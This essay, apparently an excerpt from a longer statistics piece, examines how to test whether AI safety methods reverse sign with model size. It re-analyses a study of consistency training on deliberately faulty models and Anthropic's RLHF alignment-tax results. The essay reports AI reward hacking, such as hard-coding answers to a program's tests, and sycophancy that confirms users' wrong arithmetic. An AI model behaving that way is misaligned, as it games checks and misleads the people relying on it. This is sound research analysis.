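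A team may also want to know how widespread the harm is. Heller and Solari show how to calculate a lower limit on the number of harmful effects in any group of results. The limit stays valid even if the team chose the group after seeing the data. For example, the team could say that at least three methods do harm at 70B, even if it can't name all three.

### Which tests to count

A correction for multiple comparisons depends on the set of tests it covers, called the family. *Consistency Training* corrected its 28 method-level tests together but left four other tests, one per fault, uncorrected on the grounds that there were only four. Correcting them would not have changed the results, because three were significant by a wide margin and the fourth had a p-value of 1. Neither set compares model sizes, so a claim that one of the four faults reverses at 70B needs its own family of at least four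 tests.

Researchers disagree about which tests belong in a family partly because they are answering different questions. A developer who has already decided to use one method against sycophancy needs only the result for that combination, not the other 27. But if the researchers searched all 28 combinations and put the most striking reversal in the summary, the family includes every result they could have chosen. A reasonable rule is to include every test that the team would have reported as a reversal if it had been significant. Defining the family by publication works badly, because a team could weaken the correction by splitting one study into seven papers.

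Some statisticians would fit a multilevel model instead of correcting for multiple comparisons. *In one of life's horrible ironies* (Gelman, 2014) compares two papers that Gelman co-wrote. The 2012 paper argues that researchers usually need not worry about multiple comparisons, and *The garden of forking paths* (Gelman and Loken, 2013) describes how such comparisons mislead. They are compatible because the 2012 argument relies on multilevel models, which use partial pooling, while the 2013 paper concerns p-values for a comparison that someone picked out. The 2013 paper also warns that multilevel results can depend heavily on the model's assumptions when there are few comparisons. That favours modelling all 28 combinations together instead of only the three sizes of one intervention.

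### One test, chosen after seeing the data

The ISIS-2 analysts searched the star signs deliberately, to make a point. Gelman and Loken argue that most researchers with false findings did not search deliberately. They ran one reasonable analysis, but would have run a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. A test on data $y$ with analysis choices $\phi$, such as which runs to exclude, can be written as $T(y;\phi)$. A p-value is calculated as if $\phi$ were fixed. If the choices depend on the data, the test is $T(y;\phi(y))$, and calculating its false-positive rate requires accounting for every analysis the researchers might have run.

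One of Gelman and Loken's examples is a claimed reversal. A study reported that ovulation made single women more likely to vote for Barack Obama and married women more likely to vote for Mitt Romney. Gelman and Loken point out that the opposite pattern would also have fitted the theory, as would an effect in all women. The researchers also had a choice in how to define the groups, and they counted women who were engaged or living with a partner as married. They compared days 7–14 of the menstrual cycle with days 17–25, whereas a similar study in the same journal that year compared days 6–14 with all other days. Researchers who study model size make the same kind of choice when they decide whether a 20B model is small or large.

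Even one such choice can raise the false-positive rate. Suppose a method helps strongly at 7B and does nothing at 70B, so a reversal test has a 5% false-positive rate. If one automated judge's scores show no significant harm at 70B, the team decides that a second judge is more suitable and uses its scores instead. If the errors in the two estimates have a correlation of 0.5, the false-positive rate rises to about 9%, although the team would report only one judge and one test in the published paper.

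The choices in the next table would all be easy to defend in a study like *Consistency Training*.

| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Share of runs that improved; average change in points | 2 |
| Judge's cut-off for a bad answer, out of 100 | 20; 30; 40 | 3 |
| Incoherent answers | Leave out; count as harmless | 2 |
| Runs that never acquired the fault | Exclude; keep | 2 |
| Sizes | 7–20B against 70B; 7–9B against 20–70B; trend line | 3 |
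| Models | Base; chat; both | 3 |
| Checkpoint (saved stage of training) | Last; best on separate questions | 2 |

These choices give $2 \times 3 \times 2 \times 2 \times 3 \times 3 \times 2 = 432$ analyses of one method and one fault, or 12,096 for all 28 combinations of method and fault. Because the analyses use the same runs, they are much less likely to produce a false positive than 432 independent tests, but a team could still reach many different results without feeling that it had a choice.

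*Consistency Training* checked one of these choices, the judge's cut-off for emergent misalignment. It recalculated the results with five cut-offs from 20 to 40. At least 96% of the runs improved at each cut-off, so the direction was very stable, but the average improvement ranged from 1.6 to 6.7 points. The study used a threshold of 5 points for calling an effect non-neutral, so by that standard the verdict on these runs would depend on the cut-off.

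In other data, analysis choices can change even the sign of an estimate. Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, had AI agents run 4,946 analyses of three fixed datasets. An AI auditor rejected a third of them as invalid. Among the rest, estimates of how watching television news relates to people's political consistency ranged from negative to positive. The share of agents that found support for the hypothesis was 34 to 66 percentage points higher, depending on the dataset, when they were told to look for support than when they were told the hypothesis was implausible.

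A table of analysis choices is unlikely to capture everything that matters. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) cites a study in which many teams analysed the same data, and the choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in results.

### Wrong signs and exaggerated effects

Significant results are also less reliable in small studies. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) defines two ways these results can be wrong. A sign error (Type S) is a significant estimate in the wrong direction. The exaggeration ratio (Type M) is the average size of significant estimates divided by the size of the true effect.

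If the true effect is $d$ standard errors from zero, an estimate is significant in the right direction with probability $\Phi(d-1.96)$ and in the wrong direction with probability $\Phi(-d-1.96)$. Suppose safety training has a true benefit of 2 points at 70B and the standard error is 4 points, so $d = 0.5$. The probability of a significant benefit is then 7.2%, and the probability of a significant harm is 0.7%. Only about 8% of such studies would produce a significant estimate, and about 9% of those estimates ($0.7/7.9$) would show a harm.

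| True effect (standard error 4) | Chance of a significant result | Wrong sign, if significant | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 6% | 24% | 9.4 times |
| −2 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| −4 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| −11.2 | 80% | Almost never | 1.1 times |

Exaggeration is the more common problem. An estimate has to be at least 7.8 points from zero to be significant, so if the true effect is −2, every significant estimate is at least 3.9 times as large in magnitude.

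Gelman and Carlin apply this to a study of 2,972 people in which attractive parents appeared 8 percentage points more likely to have daughters (p = 0.015). Earlier research suggested a true difference of well under 1 point. Even if it were 1 point, significant results would overstate its size eightfold on average, and 19% of them would have the wrong sign. At 0.1 points, 46% would have the wrong sign.

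Each added comparison is another chance for a sign error that can look like a reversal. Suppose all 28 combinations have a large benefit at 7B and a true benefit of 2 points at 70B, again with a standard error of 4. Each has a 1.6% chance of passing the two-size test for a reversal. The chance that at least one passes is 36%, even though every method helps at both sizes.

Lakens et al. (2026) argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* that instead of calculating these errors, researchers should test against the smallest effect that matters. For example, to show a harm of more than 2 points with a standard error of 4, an estimate would need to be above $2 + 1.64 \times 4 \approx 8.6$. *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025) quotes Gelman as saying that the calculations are mainly useful as rhetoric. Testing against a minimum effect is the better rule for deciding whether to report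 a reversal, but the sign-error calculation can still quickly show that a planned study is too small. The effect size assumed in that calculation has to come from outside the study, because the study's own significant estimate is probably exaggerated.

### Fixing or showing the choices

Preregistration is the most direct remedy. To test for a reversal, the team would write down in advance the model sizes and how it will group them, the outcome, the judge and its cut-off, the checkpoint, the rules for excluding runs, the reversal test and the number of tests in the family. It should also predict which size will show harm. A vague plan would leave most of the 432 analyses open. Preregistration also doesn't correct a biased judge. Gelman and Loken add that it means little for data the researchers already know well, which would include published results on popular open models.

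New runs avoid that problem. Gelman and Loken describe a psychology team that found a large, significant relationship between political attitudes and perception. The team then repeated the experiment on a large new sample with a fixed plan. They estimated that the repeat had more than a 99% chance of success, but it failed (p = 0.59). Aamir and Bin Adil's preregistered follow-up with paraphrased objections also failed to reproduce their earlier result for Llama-1B.

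Holding back one model family works in a similar way. A team could explore with Qwen and Llama models, write down one reversal test, and run it on Gemma. The Gemma models have to cover the same sizes, and the team can use them only once. If the test fails, the reversal might be real but specific to Qwen and Llama, or the Gemma test might be too small to detect it. If the team plans for 80% power using an estimate twice the true effect, the actual power is only 29%.

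When the data already exist, researchers can run every defensible analysis and show the full range of results. This is called a multiverse analysis, or a specification curve when it plots the estimates in order with the choices underneath. Bertran and colleagues recommend this approach for all AI-generated analyses, along with publishing the prompts. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that including many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide a real effect, and that AI tools could generate many results for researchers to pick from.

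The results also need a joint test, because the analyses overlap. One option is to shuffle the labels "trained" and "control" among the 70B runs, repeat all 432 analyses, and count how often the shuffled data show at least as much harm as the real data. With three trained and three control runs, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value cannot be below 0.05. With one of each, there are only two ways, so the p-value cannot be below 0.5 and the test is useless. Agreement among the 432 analyses does not help in that case, because they all use the same two runs and one unlucky run could skew them all.

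In a blind analysis, a colleague renames the two arms A and B, separately at each size, and the analyst settles all the choices before learning which is which. Because this hides the sign of each effect, the analyst cannot steer toward a reversal. The analyst can still favour choices that make the arms look very different, and may recognise the trained models from the way they refuse. Blinding takes no extra compute, so it is worth doing even when there is only one run at the largest size.

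### Room for exploration

Researchers may object that rules like these would prevent discoveries, because nobody can preregister a reversal that nobody expects. Gelman and Loken largely agree. They say their most important hypotheses came from looking at data, and they do not want statistical purity to "strait-jacket" science. In *Forking paths and workflow in statistical practice and communication* (2024), Gelman treats the forking paths of exploratory analysis as something to understand better, apart from their effect on p-values.

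They reply that exploration can stay unrestricted if researchers stop presenting its p-values as confirmation. Where new data are easy to collect, they suggest running half as many original experiments and pairing each with a preregistered repeat. This is realistic for 7B models, but a repeat at 70B may be too expensive. In that case, it makes sense to report the reversal as exploratory, as *Consistency Training* does for its 70B results, and to publish the exact test that another team should run. Even if no one has run that test yet, a tentative sign of serious harm can be reason enough for a developer to check the method on the large model before using it.

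## Two published reversals re-examined

Two published results come close to a true sign reversal. In one, training models to agree with themselves made smaller models cheat less and 70B models cheat more. In the other, training on human feedback lowered test scores for small models and raised them for large ones.

### Training faulty models to agree with themselves

Consistency training teaches a model to give similar answers when someone rephrases a question or samples several answers to it. It needs few human labels because the training signal comes from the model's own answers or its confidence in them. Developers already use related steps, and *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* lists the training of Llama, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 2.5 as examples. The method could entrench whatever a model already does consistently, including bad behavior.

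Africa and Mani tested this on model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to show a fault. They first fine-tuned a model on examples of the fault. The faulty model then answered new prompts, and one of five methods turned its answers into training labels:

- Self-confidence samples three answers and keeps the one to which the model gives the highest average log-probability.
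- Diverse decoding produces three answers by different procedures, and a separate 1.5B model picks the best.
- Multi-view consistency asks for a plain answer, a step-by-step answer and a structured one, and keeps the plain answer only if it agrees with at least one of the others.
- Self-refinement has the model improve its own draft.
- Self-rewarding has the model score its answer from 0 to 5 and adds the score to the label.

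Finally, they fine-tuned the faulty model on these labels. The effect is the fault rate after this fine-tuning minus the rate just before it.

Two other methods train the model directly so that a misleading addition to a prompt does not change its answer or its internal activity. They cut reward hacking by 55 and 49 points in the smaller models, but left models scoring 26% to 28% on a general-knowledge test where guessing would score 25%. Africa and Mani did not run these methods at 70B, so the results are not evidence of a reversal.

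The study covered four faults. Reward hacking means gaming the stated goal of a task, for example by hard-coding the answers to a program's tests. Emergent misalignment came from training on risky financial advice. For spurious correlations, the models learned to treat any restaurant review that mentions "ambiance" as positive. For sycophancy, they learned to confirm a user's answer to an arithmetic problem even when it was wrong.

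The five smaller models (Llama-3.1-8B base, Llama-3.1-8B chat, Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B) had five seeds each. The base and chat versions of Llama-3.1-70B had one seed each. That makes 27 faulty models per fault, or 108 in all. The paper gives a total of 602 runs, but its tables add up to 682. The tables list 80 runs for each of the two direct methods, while the text gives 80 for both together.

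These are the results for the five label-generation methods:

| Fault | Improved, 7B–20B | Average change | Improved, 70B | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 72 of 125 (58%) | −9.1 | 0 of 10 | +23.0 |
| Emergent misalignment | 67 of 110 (61%) | −1.8 | 10 of 10 | −22.2 |
| Spurious correlations | 57 of 123 (46%) | −0.3 | 9 of 10 | −25.5 |
| Sycophancy | 30 of 124 (24%) | +4.2 | 4 of 10 | +8.2 |

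Only the effect on reward hacking seems to reverse. Emergent misalignment improved and sycophancy worsened at both scales, while the effect on spurious correlations went from about zero to a large benefit. Africa and Mani describe the 70B results as exploratory.

### Counting the runs that improved

The paper's significance tests pool all model sizes, so the counts for the smaller models have to be calculated from the totals. For reward hacking, the tests cover 27 runs of each of five methods. The numbers of runs that improved were 11, 20, 11, 20 and 10, for a total of 72 out of 135. None of the ten 70B runs improved, so all 72 improvements came from the 125 runs on smaller models.

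Suppose for now that every run is independent. If the training had no effect, each run would be equally likely to improve or get worse, which leads to three tests:

1. For a benefit at the smaller sizes, the expected number of improvements is 62.5, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{125}/2 = 5.59$. With the usual half-unit correction, 72 is $(71.5 - 62.5)/5.59 = 1.61$ standard deviations above that. The one-sided p-value is 0.054 and the two-sided one is 0.11.
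2. For a harm at 70B, the probability that all ten runs fail to improve is $(1/2)^{10} = 0.001$, or 0.002 two-sided.
3. For a difference between the sizes, Fisher's exact test takes the 72 improvements as given and asks how often none of them would fall among ten runs picked at random. The answer is $\binom{63}{10}/\binom{135}{10} = 0.0003$.

The effect clearly differs between the two groups of models, but the evidence for a reversal just misses the 5% level. The p-value for a reversal is the larger of the two one-sided values, 0.054, which comes from the test for a benefit in the smaller models. Those models had twelve times as many runs as the larger ones.

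The paper reports much stronger evidence of that benefit, with 63% of 175 runs improving (p < 0.001). But this figure includes the two direct methods, which improved 39 of 40 runs. It also includes the ten failures at 70B.

I would give little weight to the failure to reach significance at the 5% level, though. A sign test should leave out runs that did not change, but the paper counts them as failures to improve. If one of the 53 runs counted as failures was in fact unchanged, leaving it out makes the count 72 of 124 and lowers the p-value to 0.044. The reward-hacking test has only 24 tasks, so an unchanged score is quite possible.

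### Average changes instead of counts

The benefit looks much stronger when measured by the average change. In the smaller models, the five methods changed reward hacking by −2.8, −27.7, −2.0, −11.6 and −1.5 points, an average of −9.1. These averages and the published standard deviations imply an overall standard deviation of about 20.3 points across the 125 runs. The standard error of the overall average is therefore $20.3/\sqrt{125} = 1.8$ points, which puts the average five standard errors below zero.

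The paper reports an average of +23 at 70B but no standard deviation. In smaller models trained with the same method, the standard deviation across runs is typically 17.6 points. If that also holds at 70B, the standard error is $17.6/\sqrt{10} = 5.6$, which puts the harm about four standard errors from zero. Both the benefit in small models and the harm at 70B would then pass the test easily.

The two approaches disagree because a few runs improved far more than the rest. Diverse decoding cut reward hacking by 61.3 points in the base Llama-8B, 36.7 in the chat version and 44.7 in Mistral-7B. Those 15 runs account for 63% of the net reduction, and the other 110 runs improved by only 3.9 points on average. In GPT-OSS-20B, the best of the five methods cut reward hacking by only 0.7 points. Three of the methods (self-confidence, multi-view consistency and self-rewarding) improved only 32 of their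 75 runs at the smaller sizes, so the evidence that consistency training reduces reward hacking in small models comes from diverse decoding and self-refinement.

Those two methods improved 40 of 50 runs at the smaller sizes and harmed all four at 70B. The benefit at the smaller sizes is now clear, but the harm at 70B has a one-sided p-value of 0.06, so the reversal narrowly fails the test again, this time because of the 70B result.

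The paper does not list the 70B changes by method, but two of them can be recovered. Diverse decoding has an average of −27.7 over the 25 smaller runs and −21.5 over what appear to be all 27. The two 70B runs must then average

$$\frac{27 \times (-21.5) - 25 \times (-27.7)}{2} = +56.$$

The same calculation gives about +11 for self-refinement. Diverse decoding went from an average of −49 in the two Llama-8B models to +56 in the two 70B models, by far the largest reversal in the study. With the method's own standard deviation of 28.6 points, the harm is 2.8 standard errors from zero (p = 0.003). But this is the most striking of 20 combinations of method and fault, and a Bonferroni correction raises the p-value to about 0.06.

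### Ten runs from two models

All these calculations wrongly treat the runs as independent. The five methods at each size start from the same faulty models, so the 125 smaller runs come from 25 faulty models and the ten 70B runs from two. Those two also share a pretrained model, because Meta made the chat version from the base version.

A shared starting point matters partly because the researchers subtract the same starting rate from all five results. Suppose the starting model gives one answer to each of the 24 tasks and has a true cheating rate of 50%. Its measured rate has a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If that measurement is 10 points too low, all five methods will look 10 points more harmful than they are.

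The next table shows how much this could weaken the evidence of harm at 70B. The last column again uses the standard deviation of 17.6 points from the smaller models.

| Assumption about the ten runs | Equivalent independent runs | One-sided p, from signs | One-sided p, from the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 10 | 0.001 | 0.00002 |
| The five methods on each model rise and fall together | 2 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
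| Both models rise and fall together too | 1 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

The truth probably lies between the first two rows. A test that uses only the signs needs at least five independent runs to reach the 5% level, since $(1/2)^5 \approx 0.03$. Under the usual formula for clustered data, ten runs in two groups of five are equivalent to $10/(1 + 4\rho)$ independent runs, where $\rho$ is the correlation within a group. This is at least five only if $\rho$ is 0.25 or less.

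The evidence for a benefit at the smaller sizes is also weaker if the claim is about models in general. The two Llama-8B models improved by 16.0 and 14.9 points on average. For the overall average to be −9.1, the averages for the other three models must add up to −14.7, and GPT-OSS-20B accounts for at most 0.7 points of that reduction. The evidence is strongest if the rest is split evenly between Gemma and Mistral, and even then the four families average −7.5 with a standard error of 3.0 (one-sided p = 0.04).

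The sign still changes when Llama models are compared only with each other, from −15.5 at 8B to +23.0 at 70B, so the difference between families did not create the reversal. If the five methods on a faulty model count as one observation, the 8B benefit rests on ten observations and has a one-sided p-value of 0.003. The 70B harm has p = 0.03, so the reversal is significant at the 5% level. A correction for the four faults raises the p-value to 0.13, and the reversal is then no longer significant.

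### A lower starting rate and a different recipe

The smaller models cheated on about 76% of the reward-hacking tests before consistency training. The paper doesn't give a starting rate for the two 70B models, but their rates rose by an average of 56 points with diverse decoding. Since a rate cannot exceed 100%, they must have started at an average of 44% or less.

Other figures in the paper also suggest that the 70B chat model had a lower starting rate of cheating. It cheated in 47% to 56% of the answers that the methods chose from, depending on how highly the answers scored, compared with 86% to 93% for the 8B chat model. These answers were to different prompts from those in the final test, so they are only a rough guide to the starting rate.

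With consistency training, the smaller models' cheating rate fell from about 76% to 67%. The 70B models' rate rose by 23 points from at most 44%, so they ended at no more than about 67% and cheated no more often than the smaller models. Perhaps the training moves every model toward a similar rate, and the sign of the effect depends on whether the model starts above or below it. Researchers could check this by repeating the experiment on 8B models given a milder form of the fault, so that they start near 40%.

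The training recipe also differed at 70B, where Africa and Mani used a lower learning rate and more passes through the data. Two appendices give different details, but for reward hacking, training at 70B used between two and seven times as many passes as training the smaller models. This may be why the average changes at 70B were larger for all four faults, whichever direction they went in. A fair test of size would also run the 70B recipe at 8B, which would take little compute.

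### Why the larger models might have got worse

Africa and Mani suggest that larger models cheat more coherently, so training on their own answers reinforces the cheating. They also suggest that the scores used to choose between answers may favour sophisticated cheating in large models.

They prove a result that helps test the second idea. Suppose a method samples several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, the selected answers will be worse than average, and sampling more answers widens the gap. Selection helps if higher-scoring answers are less likely to be bad, and makes no difference if the score is unrelated to bad behaviour.

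With diverse decoding on the 70B chat model, the cheating rate varied by only 9 points across the ten score bands. Selection could therefore change the share of cheating in the labels by only a few points, far too little to explain the result.

The relationship was also weak in the 8B chat model. The paper says this model's slope fits the harm seen at 70B, but that seems to be a slip. The model's highest-scoring answers showed the least cheating, so under the paper's theorem, selection should have reduced cheating, as it did in this model.

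Most of the benefit in small models seems to come from training on their own answers. In Llama-8B, using a single answer per prompt worked about as well as choosing from up to 16. Africa and Mani also fine-tuned four of the smaller models on their single most likely answers, with no selection, and reward hacking fell by 7.1 points. They did not run this control at 70B, so the harm there could come from training on self-generated answers, the consistency methods, or longer training.

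The source of the answers may also matter. In one further experiment, the five methods reduced reward hacking in Llama-8B by 24.9 points with the usual labels, by only 2.4 points when answers from the 70B chat model replaced half the labels, and by 39.0 points when answers from an 8B model replaced half. However, the paper gives a starting rate of 22.78% for this experiment, which cannot fall by 39 points. Either the starting rate or the unit must be wrong, so the result is hard to rely on.

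The study still provides fairly strong evidence that these methods affected its particular 8B and 70B Llama models differently, and weaker evidence that they harmed the 70B ones. It does not establish that model size caused the difference. Anyone planning to use diverse decoding on a 70B model has good reason to measure reward hacking before and after.

### The alignment tax that became a bonus

The second case concerns capability, so here a positive effect is a benefit. An "alignment tax" is a loss of capability caused by training a model to be safer or more helpful.

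In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) trained Anthropic models of up to 52B parameters. Crowdworkers compared pairs of answers, and a second model learned to predict which answer they would prefer. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language models to write answers that the second model scored highly.

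The team averaged accuracy on seven tests of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. With no worked examples in the prompt (zero-shot), the training lowered the scores of small models and raised those of the 13B and 52B models, which improved on every test except TriviaQA. With worked examples in the prompt (few-shot), these two models did about as well as before the training.

So whether the large models benefit from training on human feedback depends on how researchers ask the questions. This may be because the training mainly teaches a model what kind of answer to give when a question comes without worked examples. Worked examples provide the same help, so they would leave little for the training to add.

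Programming tests showed a similar pattern. Training on human feedback, which included hardly any code, made small coding models worse and large ones better. Bai and colleagues call the gains modest, and giving the original coding model a suitable prompt worked slightly better. They left out the 3B model because its training was unstable. The effect changes sign somewhere between the small models and 13B, and a 3B result would have best narrowed down where.

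It is hard to tell how much of this could be chance. The captions for these score plots mention no error bars or repeated runs, although other captions in the paper do. Without a standard error at each model size, nobody can run a reversal test. The programming test, HumanEval, has only 164 problems, so a modest gain on it would be weak evidence even with the same problems before and after training.

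Bai and colleagues point out two features of the experiment that may have favoured large models. First, the crowdworkers mostly rated answers from 52B models, so small models had to learn from comparisons between answers they would rarely have produced. Second, the format of the multiple-choice questions tended to help large models and hurt small ones, though this would affect the comparison only if training changed how well a model handles the format.

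### A similar pattern from a prompt

A year earlier, Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic had found a similar pattern without any safety training (*A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, 2021). They preceded each question with a 4,600-word prompt consisting of 14 invented conversations with a polite, helpful and accurate assistant. They tested this on models with 13M to 52B parameters.

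On two programming tests, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse and the 13B and 52B models noticeably better. Askell and colleagues think the prompt confuses small models. The reversal did not appear on Lambada, a simpler language task in which the model predicts the last word of a passage. There the prompt slightly lowered scores, and the drop did not depend much on model size. Changing the format of the Lambada questions affected scores far more than adding the prompt did.

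A big advantage of this experiment is that a prompt does not change the model. Researchers can therefore compare the same model with and without the prompt, and differences between fine-tuning runs cannot affect the result. But there was only one pretrained model at each size, so a quirk of the 13B model would show up in every test of it.

The two Anthropic results are also less independent than they look. Before using human feedback, Bai and colleagues trained models of every size to behave as if this same prompt were always present, by having them imitate the prompted 52B model. This step is called context distillation. If the comparison is with the original pretrained models, some of the tax on small models could come from context distillation rather than from human feedback.

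Neither paper suggests that the intervention made small models less safe. In the 2021 study, the prompt reduced toxic language, and when the model was continuing toxic text, the reduction was larger in larger models, which is a quantitative interaction. A developer who looked only at capability in small models might have rejected an intervention that was useful for safety and did little harm to large models' capability. Bai and colleagues warn that work on small models alone could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones.

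### Later evidence on the tax

Other teams have found a tax in small models. In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) studied OpenLLaMA-3B. They sampled several answers to each prompt, kept the one that a reward model scored highest, fine-tuned on it and repeated the process. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translation and reading comprehension. Its scores on common-sense questions first rose and then fell.

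The common-sense result shows that the sign of the effect can depend on the amount of training, even at one model size. This may explain the Anthropic result. If large models forget more slowly, a 52B model's scores could still be rising after the same amount of training that has left a 1B model's scores lower. Bai and colleagues cite evidence that larger models forget less during fine-tuning and think it helps to explain their results. Lin and colleagues did not compare model sizes systematically, so their study cannot test this explanation directly.

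Averaging the model's parameters from before and after the training reduced the tax, preserving more of the model's abilities for a given reward than nearly all the other methods tested. If forgetting causes the tax on small models, averaging should reduce it there and have less effect in large models.

The evidence for a bonus in large models is more mixed. OpenAI's InstructGPT project used models larger than 52B, and its training on human feedback still lowered scores on some public tests. According to Canale, mixing ordinary pretraining text into the training greatly reduced these losses. Bai and colleagues avoided a tax at 13B and 52B without this step. The two projects used different data, tests and training methods, so size is not the only thing that determines whether there is a tax.

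In Canale's 2026 experiments on Qwen2.5 models, a correction counted as successful only if the model's general-knowledge score stayed within 2 points of its starting value. The 0.5B model lost capability during training, and only one of its six runs to correct false answers and risky dispositions succeeded. In a repeat with Qwen3 models, the smallest model (0.6B) never succeeded on either fault.

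These results are evidence of a tax on very small models in two newer families. Canale singles out only the smallest model in each, whereas the tax in the Anthropic models disappeared somewhere below 13B. The training methods are very different, so there is no reason to expect the effect to change sign at the same size. The experiments also provide little evidence about a bonus, because the 2-point rule only guards against losses.

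### How the two cases compare

Both cases lack evidence where a test of the reversal most needs it. The consistency study has 25 faulty models for reward hacking at the smaller sizes but only two at 70B, both from one pretrained model. The Anthropic studies of the alignment tax cover several sizes, which makes a trend easier to see, but they report no estimate of how much the results would vary across repeated training runs. We can at least calculate how strong the evidence for consistency training would be under different assumptions, whereas any p-value for the alignment tax would be a guess.

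The tax on small models has been replicated more widely than the bonus at 13B and 52B, appearing in models from Anthropic, OpenLLaMA and Qwen under several kinds of training. The bonus is less certain because the results from human feedback and from the prompt share models and a training step, and because InstructGPT had losses despite using larger models. There is therefore good evidence that the tax is often worse in small models, but only moderate evidence that it becomes a gain in large ones.

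Canale's work is also indirect evidence about consistency training. Canale corrected sycophancy with one of the two direct methods that Africa and Mani did not try at 70B, and all three 72B runs reached the target. Consistency training can therefore reduce a fault in a model of this size. This does not contradict the harm that Africa and Mani found for reward hacking, because both the fault and the method were different.

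Africa and Mani found that the same method made sycophancy worse on average in their smaller models, and they offer a convincing reason for such differences. Their models were already so sycophantic that even their answers to neutral prompts were often sycophantic, and consistency training taught the models to repeat this behaviour. If a model answers neutral prompts well, the same training extends that good behaviour to other prompts. The direction of the effect then depends on how the model behaves before training, which is another reason to match starting rates before attributing a reversal to size.

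The alignment tax also has the more convincing mechanism, which is forgetting. Lin and colleagues observed that the loss grows with training and that averaging parameters reduces it, and forgetting would explain both. For reward hacking, it is plausible that large models cheat more coherently, but no experiment in the study tests this separately from the lower starting rate and the longer training.

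## How much evidence a reversal needs

Neither of the two published reversals has enough repeated runs to show whether the effect really changes sign. A team planning a new test can calculate beforehand how many runs it needs. Its confidence in a positive result should also depend on how common true reversals are.

### The number of runs

Suppose the true effects are $-d$ at 7B and $+d$ at 70B, and that results vary between training runs with a standard deviation of $s$ in every group. With $n$ trained and $n$ control runs at a size, the estimated effect there has a standard error of $s\sqrt{2/n}$. Four steps give the number of runs for an 80% chance of passing the two-size test:

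1. Each estimate must be at least 1.64 standard errors from zero, on its own side.
2. The two estimates are independent, so each must pass with probability $\sqrt{0.8} = 0.894$.
3. An estimate passes that often if the true effect lies 1.25 standard errors beyond the cutoff, or about 2.90 standard errors from zero.
4. Setting $d = 2.90 \times s\sqrt{2/n}$ and solving for $n$ gives $n \approx 17\,s^2/d^2$.

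Detecting only that the effect differs between the two sizes takes about half as many. The gap between the effects is $2d$, with standard error $2s/\sqrt{n}$. An ordinary two-sided test has 80% power when the gap is 2.80 standard errors from zero, so $n \approx 8\,s^2/d^2$.

| True effect at each size | Runs per arm at each size, both signs | Models in total, both signs | Runs per arm at each size, difference only |
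|---|---|---|---|
| $2s$ | 4 | 16 | 2 |
| $s$ | 17 | 68 | 8 |
| $s/2$ | 67 | 268 | 31 |
| $s/4$ | 268 | 1,072 | 126 |

These figures treat $s$ as known. A team that has to estimate it should add a run or two to the smallest numbers.

The failure rate of the 1B models that Chang and colleagues trained had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points between runs. If the standard deviation were the same at both model sizes and in both arms, it would take 68 models to establish a reversal with effects of −3.4 and +3.4 points. A larger reversal, with effects of −10 and +10 points, would take only about 12.

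The weaker of the two effects determines how many runs it takes to show a reversal. With effects of −12 in the small model and +2 at 70B and the same standard deviation, three runs per arm at each size would usually reveal the 14-point difference, but showing the 2-point harm would take about 37 runs per arm at 70B. If the true effect at 70B is zero, there is no reversal for more runs to detect.

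Extra runs at 7B, which are cheaper, reduce the number needed at 70B. Once the test for a benefit at 7B is practically certain to pass, the test for harm at 70B needs only an 80% chance of passing, not 89%. This cuts the 70B requirement by about a quarter, to $12.4\,s^2/d^2$ runs per arm.

### Where the factor of 16 applies

In *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018), Gelman considers a trial with two equal groups. The difference between the groups' effects, called the interaction, has twice the standard error of the average effect. If the interaction is also half as large as the average effect, its ratio to its standard error is four times smaller, and making up for this takes $4^2 = 16$ times as many participants. A trial with 80% power for the average effect then has only 10% power for the interaction, and estimates of the interaction that reach significance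 are, on average, more than three times its true size.

The factor of 16 depends heavily on the assumption that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when the effects are 15 and 25. A follow-up under the same title, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), gives a factor of 4 if the effects are 10 and 30, and 1 if they are 0 and 40. In *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, the required sample size also depends on whether the effect in the second group is smaller, absent or reversed.

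In all these cases, detecting the difference between the groups, $I$, takes $(2M/I)^2$ times as much data as detecting the average effect, $M$. When the two effects have opposite signs, $I$ is always larger than $2M$ in magnitude, so the difference takes less data to detect. For example, effects of −12 and +4 have an average of −4 and a difference of 16, so detecting the difference takes a quarter as much data.

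The factor of 16 therefore applies to a benefit that shrinks somewhat between sizes, not to one that reverses. A study just large enough to show that a safety method works on average will usually miss such shrinkage. For a reversal, establishing the sign of the weaker effect takes the most data. In the last example, showing that the +4 effect is positive takes about 1.6 times as much data as showing that the average effect of −4 is negative.

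### How rare reversals have been in medicine

Clinical statisticians have long been sceptical of reversals. Bayman and colleagues trace the distinction between quantitative and qualitative interactions to a 1982 paper by Peto, who thought quantitative interactions were common and qualitative ones less likely. In *Analysis and Interpretation of Treatment Effects in Subgroups of Patients* (1991), Yusuf, Wittes and colleagues advised that apparent qualitative interactions "should generally be disbelieved", because they had usually not been replicated consistently.

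Schandelmaier, Briel and colleagues (2020), in *Development of the Instrument to assess the Credibility of Effect Modification Analyses*, cite surveys in which 14% to 26% of trials and meta-analyses emphasised at least one possible subgroup difference. They think only a minority of such claims are true, and say attempts to replicate them are extremely rare. The original claims are often weak too. *Differential Treatment Effects of Subgroup Analyses in Phase 3 Oncology Trials*, which covers 2004 to 2020, reports that less than 1% of trials controlled the false-positive rate across their subgroups.

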